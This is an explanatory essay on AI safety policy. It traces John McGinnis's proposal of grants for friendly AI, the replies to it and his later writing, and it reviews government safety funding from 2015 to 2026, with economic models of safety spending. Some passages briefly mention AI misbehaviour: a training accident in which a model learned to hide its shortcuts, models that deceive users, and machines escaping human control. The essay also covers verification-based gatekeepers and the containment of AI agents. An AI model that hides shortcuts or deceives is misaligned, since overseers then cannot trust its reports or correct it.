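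Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

The benchmark's estimate of human performance is higher, at 77%, because it covers 92 pairs of proposals chosen for being easy to separate. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of these pairs, and agreement on those was 83%. So experts can often recognize a large difference in quality, but a funding panel's hardest decisions are between proposals of similar quality near the funding cutoff.

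In transcripts of the researchers' discussions, about a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found it confusing or did not know of earlier work. More time would help with those. It would help less with another 44%, which came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, or from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. People who expect different dangers from AI will disagree about which research would prevent them.

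The study probably understates what a real panel could do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may also have been more alike than real applications.

But reviewers in other fields also show low agreement. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported in 2018 that 43 reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of 25 applications that the NIH had eventually funded. The NIH, which is McGinnis's model, therefore has the same weakness when all the applications are fairly good.

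A panel can still do better than its members. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability *q*. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of nine such reviewers would be right about 78% of the time. But 53% is too close to chance for much confidence in this result. If the true agreement rate is 50%, *q* is also 50%, and the panel does no better than chance. Voting would also help less if the reviewers shared mistaken assumptions.

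The NIH can compare its review panels' scores with the later results of the research it funds. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that, among more than 130,000 NIH grants, those with better review scores led to more citations and patents. Grants for friendly AI would be harder to check this way, because citations can show that other researchers found a safety paper useful but not that it made a future AI friendly. A decade without a disaster might mean that the safeguards worked, or only that nobody had yet built a dangerous system.

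McGinnis's plan to expand the grant program once it had proved itself has a serious problem, because whoever decided on the expansion would need the clear definition of success that he said the government lacked.

A grant program could rely less on any one judgment by supporting many lines of research at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out areas that could each receive a share of the funding, such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and verifying that a system works as specified. Researchers can agree that an area matters but disagree about which project in it to fund.

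McGinnis hoped that better analysis would help governments decide which technologies deserved "prizes and support". In August 2026, AI could not yet judge safety research reliably. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the expert labels on 60% of the selected pairs.

### Why grants cannot replace rules

Even a panel with perfect judgment could not make anyone use the research it paid for. McGinnis expected grants to give developers "strong incentives" to take friendliness seriously. That is plausible for a university laboratory that depends on grants, but a company spending billions of dollars of its own money loses little without a grant.

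Hibbard had raised this problem in 2003. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, which would obtain researchers' breakthroughs through publication, hiring or purchase. Corporations would give their AIs values that served profit, and governments theirs values that served political and military power. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules that protected everyone else's interests.

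Grants can still change what companies do by making safeguards cheaper. Suppose a safeguard would delay a product by three months and cost its developer $500 million in sales. Without the safeguard, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth having. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it leaves the safeguard out.

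If publicly funded research shortened the delay to two weeks, the company would lose about $77 million in sales and would adopt the safeguard voluntarily. If the research shortened the delay only to one month, the company would lose about $167 million and would still refuse. The government would then have to require the safeguard, even though the research had succeeded.

The research would also make safety rules easier to write, because officials could use its results to decide which safeguards to require and how to test them. A successful grant program would therefore weaken McGinnis's best argument against regulation.

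## How others received the essay and how its author's view changed

The clearest published response to McGinnis's essay is a handful of sentences in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of ways to prevent a catastrophe from AGI, which cites more than 300 works. They released a first version in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published the final one in December 2014. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and he clearly did not share the hands-off view of government that McGinnis had attributed to the Institute.

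### Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply

They fairly summarize McGinnis as wanting the government to fund projects intended to create safe AGI and not to attempt to regulate AGI development. He wrote on his first page that regulating AI research would be impossible without empowering the worst governments, and in his abstract he called regulating potentially harmful kinds of AI "infeasible".

They used "friendly AI" only for Yudkowsky's more demanding design and called the general goal "safe AGI", meaning AGI that respects values nearly everyone shares, such as not destroying humanity. This general goal is close to what McGinnis wanted.

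Alongside McGinnis's grant program, they listed a proposal by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for an organization that would fund research teams as venture capitalists fund startups, backing promising groups and dropping any that made no significant progress. An NIH-style panel mostly judges a plan before the work begins, whereas Legg's fund would judge results along the way. It would need less foresight, but recognizing progress toward safety would still be difficult, as it would be for McGinnis's program when deciding whether to expand.

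McGinnis presented funding as an alternative to regulation, but Sotala and Yampolskiy treated both as ways to help safety get ahead of capability. Review boards could restrict dangerous research while grants sped up safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy admitted that it is hard to know what to speed up. Improving communication networks, for example, might give a hostile AI more machines to attack or make the networks more resilient.

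They also reported an argument that would have helped McGinnis. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought it might be wise to invest in AGI early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual. If so, McGinnis's rule that every funded project must advance AI as well as make it safer looks less reckless. The argument was much stronger in 2010 than it is now that hardware is abundant.

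Sotala and Yampolskiy cited McGinnis for the claim that AGI is much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. They replied that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Both this reply and McGinnis's remark about garages were guesses about how the technology would develop, and the growth of AI spending since then has favored Sotala and Yampolskiy's.

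They accepted his point about military incentives. If AGI gives a large advantage to the first country that builds it, limits in one country may lead others to speed up their work. But they were still "generally supportive of regulation", because many technologies have come under international regulation despite similar difficulties, and because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

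Invented numbers can show where the disagreement lies. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, a working agreement would cut this to 5%, and negotiators have a one in five chance of getting such an agreement. If a failed attempt has no downside, negotiating lowers the overall risk to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, so it is worth trying even though it will probably fail.

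McGinnis could reply that a failed attempt does harm, because a country that slows down while it negotiates may lose its lead to a less careful rival. If that raised the risk after a failed attempt to 25%, trying would bring the overall risk to 21%, which is worse than not trying. In this example, the attempt is worthwhile only if failure leaves the risk below 23.75%. A country can limit the harm by negotiating first and slowing down only when others do, an option McGinnis did not consider.

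Sotala and Yampolskiy repeatedly cited McGinnis together with the economist James Miller, who made similar points about secrecy and competition in *Singularity Rising* (2012). Miller was much more worried about the consequences. He thought a nation losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to stop its rival, even at the cost of most of its own population. All nations would want to avoid this, but most might still break a treaty because cheating is easy. He also expected companies to take risks because they assumed a competitor would take them otherwise. McGinnis used the same premises to recommend that the United States press ahead, which is reasonable only if a race is much less dangerous than Miller believed.

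Other mentions of the essay mostly repeat its proposal. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes the grant program and quotes McGinnis on review panels. More people have probably come across his plan on Wikipedia than in a law review. The same Wikipedia passage says the writer James Barrat suggested a partnership between government and companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which AI developers would share ideas about security.

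### Legal scholars on the same problem

The legal literature contains several answers to McGinnis's problem, but none of the best-known ones is a reply to him. One predates his essay: Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, proposed in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a federal board review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. McGinnis did not discuss this proposal, although it was for roughly the kind of domestic prohibition he called unenforceable.

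In a 2013 article on international law and emerging technologies, Grant Wilson made what Sotala and Yampolskiy considered possibly the most detailed proposal yet for regulating AGI. He wanted a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If they agreed there was, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuse, and oversight of scientific publications.

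McGinnis's objections apply only partly to this treaty. States could join it without giving up anything at first, so his complaint that no country will abandon a military technology on its own would not apply until the experts declare cause for concern. At that point, AI would be most valuable to an army and a state would have most to gain by cheating. Wilson's design would help mainly by having the institutions ready before then.

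Matthew Scherer came closest to accepting McGinnis's facts while rejecting his conclusion. In "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" (2016), he noted that people can develop AI with little visible infrastructure, in scattered places, and from components others made for other purposes. He still thought the law could influence these developers. He proposed an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The makers and sellers of a certified system would have limited liability for harm, while those of an uncertified one would be strictly liable, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence.

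Under Scherer's plan a developer could legally build an uncertified system, so officials would not have to search every garage for such systems. The plan relies largely on the threat of lawsuits to discourage unsafe development. That threat would do little to deter a foreign army or a developer with no money, and no court can compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys civilization. The plan therefore answers McGinnis much better on ordinary commercial AI than on the existential threat.

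Ryan Calo did not think the threat of an AI apocalypse deserved much attention. In "Artificial Intelligence Policy" (2017), he worried that talk of it would distract policymakers from problems such as unfair decisions, the use of force, privacy and lost jobs. McGinnis had treated officials' ignorance as a reason to avoid detailed rules, but Calo thought government could reduce that ignorance, and in 2014 he had proposed a federal robotics commission partly to build expertise. Brian Haney took the danger much more seriously in "The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence" (2018), which treats AGI as a threat to human existence.

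These writers write about the same subject as McGinnis, but that is not evidence that he influenced them. Nobody seems to have published a full-length reply to the essay, and it appears to have drawn little response for the first American law review article to set out a national policy on strong AI.

Timing is probably part of the reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that mainstream academics did not take the threat of AGI seriously, so regulation seemed unlikely in the near future. McGinnis was therefore arguing against a policy that hardly any official had proposed. Lawyers who doubted the danger had no need for his solution, and people who feared it could find similar arguments in Shulman's work and, from 2014, in Nick Bostrom's much better known book *Superintelligence*. When governments began to debate rules for advanced AI in 2023, the essay was thirteen years old and its description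 of AI research as cheap was out of date.

### A book on government and a reply to Musk

McGinnis first returned to the subject in a book, *Accelerating Democracy: Transforming Government Through Technology* (2013, according to his Northwestern Law faculty page, *John O. McGinnis*). One chapter has the same title as the essay. The book as a whole develops the essay's second argument, that democracies need better information to keep up with fast technological change. Sources of that information include AI, policy experiments, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices show how likely the bettors think each event is.

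In this setting, the case for AI depends less on machines with human-level ability. A government can learn from a prediction market or a well-designed experiment without any AI, and even a limited program can help it analyze the results. The setting also weakens the essay's claim that AI is the only fast-moving technology that helps society judge the others, because cheap computing and the internet made prediction markets practical.

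In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was the "biggest risk we face as a civilization" and urged them to regulate it. McGinnis answered within days in Law & Liberty, an online magazine. He agreed that AI was making huge progress but doubted that the risk was as great as Musk thought. He wrote that governments should accelerate AI, and he repeated his call for grants to develop friendly AI.

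His view of how AI works had changed. In 2010 he had expected programmers to supply the software for strong AI. Now he pointed out that Google's AlphaGo, which had just beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, had learned from examples and simulated games instead of being programmed with strategies. (He wrote that the examples were 30 million games, but they were 30 million board positions.) He thought the same methods could give machines something like intuition in many other fields, and he warned lawyers that theirs might be next.

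McGinnis also came to focus on a different rival. The essay's examples of hostile governments were Iran and North Korea, but in 2017 he named China as America's greatest competitor. He feared that the United States would fall behind even without regulation, because AI learns from data and a country as large as China generates more of it. He thought China also had a potentially larger pool of researchers and universities more oriented toward science. He saw America's advantages as its best universities and a freer, more attractive society.

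This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI research can be done in a garage. If a large population and abundant data give China an advantage, then a small secret project has a serious disadvantage, and inspectors could concentrate on large organizations. An agreement would also need fewer members if only a few countries could compete for the lead. But China is a far more capable competitor than North Korea, so the United States would lose more if China broke an agreement. McGinnis mentioned only the last of these implications, and he did not revisit the claim about garage research.

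He now proposed giving green cards, which allow foreigners to live and work permanently in the United States, to anyone with a doctorate from a genuine university and to any student accepted into an American doctoral program in computer science. Applicants would first have to pass a security check. This could do more to put the United States ahead than training the same number of people at home. If the United States and a rival each have 100 researchers, training ten more Americans makes the balance 110 to 100, while attracting ten from the rival makes it 110 to 90. The gain is smaller if the researchers come from a friendly country or would have moved to America anyway.

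McGinnis counted green cards as a safety measure because he thought a free society was less likely to produce malevolent AI. But green cards would not in themselves make AI safer, because an immigrant could work on any kind of AI. McGinnis also wrote that having the government "direct and restrict" AI is much the same as slowing it down. Yet grants for friendly AI also direct research, and he thought they would accelerate it, so his real objection seems to have been to compulsion.

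### The argument against a licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. McGinnis opposed the idea in an article for Law & Liberty, and RealClearBooks published the article's central passage on 2 June in *AI's Future* (2023). "Accelerating AI" had warned against "complex regulations" without saying which ones. In opposing this specific proposal, McGinnis gave a reason he had not used in 2010.

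He expected established companies to capture the agency. Because the risks of new AI are speculative, officials would have wide discretion over who got a license, and companies would lobby them to keep competitors out. OpenAI and other established developers would get through the bureaucracy more easily than startups. Investors would also hesitate to back a company that might be refused a license.

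Suppose a new AI product costs $50 million to develop and brings in $70 million if an agency licenses it. A startup with a 30% chance of refusal has an expected revenue of $49 million, so investors won't fund it. A large company with experienced lawyers and only a 10% chance of refusal has an expected revenue of $63 million, so it goes ahead. The agency has reduced competition without showing that the startup's product was any more dangerous.

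This is a good argument against licensing every AI company, but a weaker one against the licensing Altman had described, which would have applied only above a threshold of capability and was supposed to spare smaller companies. Under such a rule, a startup could adapt an existing model without a license but would need one to train a leading model of its own, so McGinnis's concern about competition still applies in that case. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made a similar point about lobbying ten years earlier. They thought lobbying made the success of regulation uncertain, but they still supported regulation.

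McGinnis also wrote that fewer AI companies would worsen problems that AI might help with, such as climate change, and would benefit America's adversaries. He concluded that an agency that licensed only firms it thought safe would "make Americans less safe". Both points continue the essay's argument.

But the licensing argument assumes that regulation would stop people from developing AI. In the essay, McGinnis argues that a domestic ban would fail because researchers could easily evade it and the rewards are large. In 2023 he argues that the threat of losing a license is enough to keep investors away from AI companies. The two claims are compatible if rules bind American companies but have no effect on foreign governments. In that case, however, he can no longer call domestic regulation futile and must instead argue that it does too much damage. That damage has to be weighed against the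 harm the rule might prevent, so his case depends more heavily on his view that the danger is speculative.

### "America's Bet on AI"

McGinnis gave his fullest recent account of AI policy in an August 2025 article for Law & Liberty, which the blog Awesome Capital reposted in *America's Bet on AI* (2025). He now called AI the most important trend of the time and expected it to change human life more than anything since the Industrial Revolution. He predicted that AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves, would work alone for several hours by 2026 or 2027 and for days or even weeks by the end of the decade.

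Economic growth had become one of McGinnis's main reasons for wanting AI developed quickly. He put the US national debt at about 120% of annual output and the yearly deficit at about 6%. He thought neither party would raise taxes or cut spending enough to fix this, so he saw faster growth as the only solution and AI as its most plausible source. On his figures, a debt of $120 for every $100 of output rises to $126 after a year, so output has to grow to $105 to keep the ratio steady. With inflation at 2%, that requires real growth of about 3% a year, and reducing the ratio requires more.

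Most of the article praises the three executive orders that President Trump issued with his AI Action Plan in July 2025. The first speeds up permits for data centers. McGinnis approved of it because it relies more on deregulation than on subsidy. He wrote that AI is so promising that "the efficient capital market ecosystem is sufficient to supply funds", and that regulation is the obstacle.

He also praised the second order, which lets federal agencies help finance exports of American chips, models and software to allies, so he did not object to public money in general. He compared the resulting network to the military alliances and trade agreements that held the West together during the Cold War. In 2010 he had relied mainly on American power to keep the peace and mentioned only in passing that other advanced industrial nations could also be trusted with AI weapons. By 2025 he supported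 a strategy that included binding allies to American technology.

To support this, he quoted a passage by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI. Amodei hoped the coalition would eventually persuade its adversaries to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". That would be a form of negotiated restraint, in which the stronger side offers a share of the gains and the weaker side accepts because it can no longer win. McGinnis had dismissed a global agreement in 2010 partly because hostile governments would have no reason to join. Amodei's passage describes a possible reason, though it depends on the democracies winning most of the race first.

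The third order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". McGinnis liked that it sets conditions on government contracts instead of giving companies direct orders, which might violate their freedom of speech. He thought the government had a compelling interest in keeping bias out of its own work.

This keeps one element of the 2010 plan, which depended on officials being able to trust what AI told them. But to enforce the order, the government must define a neutral model, which may be as hard as defining a friendly one. In 2010 McGinnis thought the government knew too little to write requirements for friendly AI. If it can require the models it buys to be neutral, it could also require them to pass a safety test, and he does not explain in the article why it should do only the first.

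### Whether McGinnis changed his mind

In each article over these fifteen years, McGinnis argued against restraint on the ground that slowing AI in America would help a worse government, though the government he had in mind changed. He supported grants for friendly AI in the essay and in his 2017 reply to Musk, but the 2025 article never mentions friendly AI or the danger that machines might escape human control.

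This omission is noticeable because McGinnis was now predicting machines that could pursue a goal for weeks without supervision. The essay's reasons for funding safety research apply much more strongly to such machines than to anything that existed in 2010. He also did not mention that the Action Plan he was praising called for federal investment in understanding and controlling AI systems.

This is still too little evidence to say that McGinnis rejected government grants for safety research. He was writing about three executive orders, none of which concerns safety research, and he said nothing against such research. His remark about capital markets was about paying for data centers. His argument about licensing doesn't show that he rejected the grants either, because a person can oppose a licensing agency and still want the government to pay for safety research, as he did in the essay.

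McGinnis seems to have still had another part of the essay in mind in 2023. According to the summary of the licensing article in Law & Liberty's list of his work, he warned that a licensing agency would leave Americans more exposed to problems that AI can help to address. By 2025 he was describing the benefits of AI mainly as growth, better medicine, cheaper legal work and military strength. He no longer mentioned its use in judging the dangers of other technologies, which had been his second reason for public support.

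His point about capital markets is a good reason to stop subsidizing AI in general, but it does not apply to safety research, which investors have less reason to fund. The essay's argument from spillovers would still support public funding for that research.

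## What governments went on to fund, 2015 to 2026

Private donors funded the first large grant competition for AI safety, five years after the essay. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants.

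The projects ranged from having AI systems learn people's preferences by observing their behavior to keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. One grant went to Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, to study how a system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers didn't anticipate. Six years earlier, the AAAI's panel had wanted scientists to reassure the public about the more radical dangers of AI.

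Open Philanthropy, a foundation that contributed $1.186 million, reviewed the grants after eighteen months. The grant holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or taken part in 87 workshops. The foundation thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was surprised by how cheap many of them were. Their budgets averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

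One member of the review panel may have decided about a tenth of the awards. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the panel as an adviser to the foundation and argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round without him. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

Afterwards, the foundation worried most that some applicants had described their existing work as safety research and then carried on as before. Yudkowsky had predicted something similar when he compared a law requiring friendly AI to a law requiring modular code. A panel that reads only proposals has trouble catching this, because the difference appears in what researchers do once they are funded.

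### The National Science Foundation's program

The American program closest to McGinnis's proposal opened in February 2023, almost thirteen years after the essay. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, offered $20 million over two years through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Of that, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. Projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profits could apply.

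NSF avoided McGinnis's problem that government could not define a friendly AI by asking each applicant to supply a definition. A proposal had to state in plain English what safety meant for its system, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how the researchers would test this. This works for individual projects, but it leaves the government without a common measure for deciding whether the whole program deserves more money.

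Unlike McGinnis, NSF did not require projects to advance AI. It also refused proposals that would make AI safer mainly as a side effect of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. That rule excludes performance research relabeled as safety research, which is common, and makes the grants less likely to help a careless developer.

NSF spent $10.9 million on the first 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems and other machines that act in the physical world. A team at the University of Virginia set out to find rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which self-driving software fails, and to use them to improve it. Two of the 11 projects concerned systems that generate text or other content, including one at Harvard on the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI. Most of the funded work counts as friendly AI research only under the broader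 of McGinnis's two definitions, which also covers preventing harm that AI causes through stupidity.

NSF planned to spend another $10 million in 2024. It has since archived the program, so researchers can no longer apply.

### Britain's two programs

Britain has put more money into this work than NSF did, through two bodies. One is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious research that might fail. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

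The program relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Testing a pump controller on a thousand cases shows that it worked in those cases, while a proof covers every case in the specification. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a small, trusted piece of software can check one with little computation. People can let an untrusted AI search for the proof, because a faulty proof fails the check.

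This approach partly avoids the question of whether the AI is friendly, since people rely on the checker rather than the AI's motives. The specification becomes the weak point. A proof about the pump is of little use if whoever wrote the specification forgot that a valve can stick, and a proof that a system keeps within an "acceptable" level of risk depends on who decided what was acceptable. ARIA has sought research on both problems.

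The program's history is the best available evidence on whether a modest public fund can keep up with the companies. ARIA set aside £18 million for machine learning, to adapt AI models to its verification tools. It abandoned that plan in November 2025, explaining in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced too quickly for specialized systems to be worth the investment. It redirected the £18 million to the tools themselves, so that any capable model could use them.

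*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that program director Ammann published in May 2026, gave a second reason for changing course. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first checks the AI's outputs against a specification. Ammann now thought timely international agreement on this was less likely. The original plan thus needed something close to a rule, and without one the agency turned to making society harder to attack.

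ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for uses such as energy grids and supply chains, and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. This work resembles McGinnis's hope that friendly AI would help people defend themselves against other AI, but it depends on defenders completing their proofs before attackers find the flaws, rather than on ARIA's AI having more calculating power.

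Britain's other program is closer to what McGinnis described. The government's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 to fund alignment research in many disciplines, including computer science and cognitive science, the two fields McGinnis wanted on his panels. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients also get advice from the Institute's researchers and computing resources for experiments that universities could not normally afford.

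The recipients come from eight countries, and the money comes from governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. McGinnis expected government to pay developers to take safety seriously, but some developers are paying into this government fund.

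The government promised a second round when it announced the first awards in February 2026. By August, applications were closed and the UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Sixty projects had barely started by then, so nobody had much evidence to decide whether to expand.

### Canada, the European Union and the American plan of 2025

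Canada set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. That institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research support the Alignment Project, so some Canadian spending overlaps with the British program. The European Union has mostly paid for research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research program, so its spending on safety is hard to separate from the rest.

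In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a program, with NSF and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to understand AI systems, control them and make them robust. The plan also opposed burdensome regulation, so it was the closest the federal government had come to adopting McGinnis's whole policy. But the recommendation was a statement of intent, with no budget to compare with those of the British programs.

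### How the programs differ from the essay's design

The table compares the three public programs with McGinnis's proposal.

| Program | Who chooses | Must AI advance too? | Size | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis's proposal | Panels of computer and cognitive scientists | Yes | "Modest" at first | Progress toward friendly AI, with no measure given |
| NSF | Staff, advised by outside reviewers | No | $20 million planned | Developers can back safety claims with rigorous evidence |
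| ARIA | A program director and staff | Only at verification | £59 million | Proofs that work on real software and hardware |
| Alignment Project | The funders, with expert advisers | No | Over £27 million | Progress in alignment research, with no single measure |

The three programs kept McGinnis's central idea of having experts choose among researchers' proposals, but not his requirement that every project advance AI. ARIA gave up the part of its program that came closest to trying to meet that requirement.

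ARIA has the clearest test, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. It can use this test because it chose a narrower goal than friendly AI. The other two face the difficulty Open Philanthropy described in 2017, when it could count papers and workshops but found it hard to say how much they had helped.

McGinnis probably had no influence on these programs. None of the funders mentions his essay in explaining why it set up its program. The documented influence came from researchers and donors. Open Philanthropy reports that an NSF official contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and that Russell argued for including similar language in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy later helped pay for NSF's safety program. The programs can still show whether McGinnis's idea works.

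### The sums in proportion

The three public programs total roughly $135 million, including the private contributions, at about $1.33 to the pound. General AI research receives far more. By 2023, NSF and its partners had committed nearly $500 million to 25 National AI Research Institutes, university centers that study AI and its uses, and in 2025 they announced another $100 million. A typical institute receives up to $20 million over five years, so NSF planned to spend about as much on its whole safety program as on one institute. Some of the institutes study trustworthy AI, which narrows the gap a little.

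Private donors have also outspent NSF. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy alone offered about $40 million for technical safety research.

Companies spend far more than these programs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure, so the combined budgets of all three programs would have covered a little over a day of its spending.

A small budget may be enough, because research can be cheap and good researchers scarce. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles I. Jones tries to work out the right amount. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety spending for about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. Safety spending leaves people less to consume during those years but makes them more likely to live out the rest of their lives.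 The best amount is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption given up for it.

If *x* is spending and *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending at all, the remaining risk is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

Here *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the money is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's main case has these assumptions:

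- The risk without any spending is 1%.
- Half of that risk can be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about the figure that US agencies use when they assess safety rules.
- People care only about those already alive, so future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones found that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or the spending did little good. The abstract of the published chapter repeats the conclusion that at least 1% is justified in most scenarios.

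The main result does not fit Jones's own figures, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of income, or about $134,000 at a GDP of $85,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million, or about a quarter of the cost. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

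If the cost is counted in all ten years and the other assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero at a risk of 1%, and spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates still has a reason to spend enormous sums, but a risk of 1% would justify that only if safety research is more effective than Jones assumed.

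That effectiveness is the least certain number in the model. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the value Jones used is a guess. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches an even larger figure, finding that people should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate a risk near the bottom of the experts' range. The estimate leaves open whether any amount of money could do so. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have.

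One can hold these doubts and still think current public spending is far too low. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. If the right amount were only a thousandth of that, it would still be thirty times what NSF planned to spend each year. A government could not spend $300 billion well at short notice, though, because too few researchers know the field and many others would have reason to relabel their existing work. McGinnis's advice to start small made sense for this reason, but it assumed that funding would start in 2010.

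Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would charge AI companies for the danger they impose on everyone else, which McGinnis's subsidy alone does not do.

### Safety research inside the companies

McGinnis pictured scientists applying to the government for money to make AI safe. Much of that work now happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, without a grant panel selecting it. Anthropic ran the experiments on Claude's behavior in ethical dilemmas, and the training accident that led a model to hide its shortcuts happened at Google.

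Companies have commercial reasons to do some of this. A model that ignores instructions or deceives its users is a worse product, so companies get part of the benefit of fixing it. They have less reason to study dangers that will appear only in later systems, or to develop tests that might show their own products to be unsafe, so public money is most useful for that work.

Companies also have the best research tools. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's AI agents outdid experienced researchers. Each trial needed only one chip, which a university could easily afford, but a company can use its strongest models before outsiders have access to them. If AI does more of the research, a grant that pays mainly for graduate students will buy a shrinking share of it.

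Relying on companies is risky because they can change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Governments can cancel programs too, as researchers waiting for the Alignment Project's second round discovered, but a grant already awarded usually pays for a project until it is finished.

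Companies also decide which of their findings to publish. Outside researchers can check those findings only if they have money, computing power and access to the models, and a government grant reliably provides only the money. The Alignment Project also supplies some computing power, partly with money from the companies whose models its researchers may need to criticize.

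## Whether restraint is unworkable: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

McGinnis claimed only that restraint would fail under "current technology and current geopolitics". Both have since changed. Training a leading model now takes a vast amount of hardware, China has replaced Iran and North Korea as the rival that most worries American officials, and several governments have passed laws that bind AI developers.

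### Large projects are hard to hide

McGinnis thought inspectors could not verify a ban because AI research needs so little equipment. Training the most capable models now takes a lot of equipment. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100 chips, assuming each spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 160,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a data center that large, and somebody has to supply its electricity.

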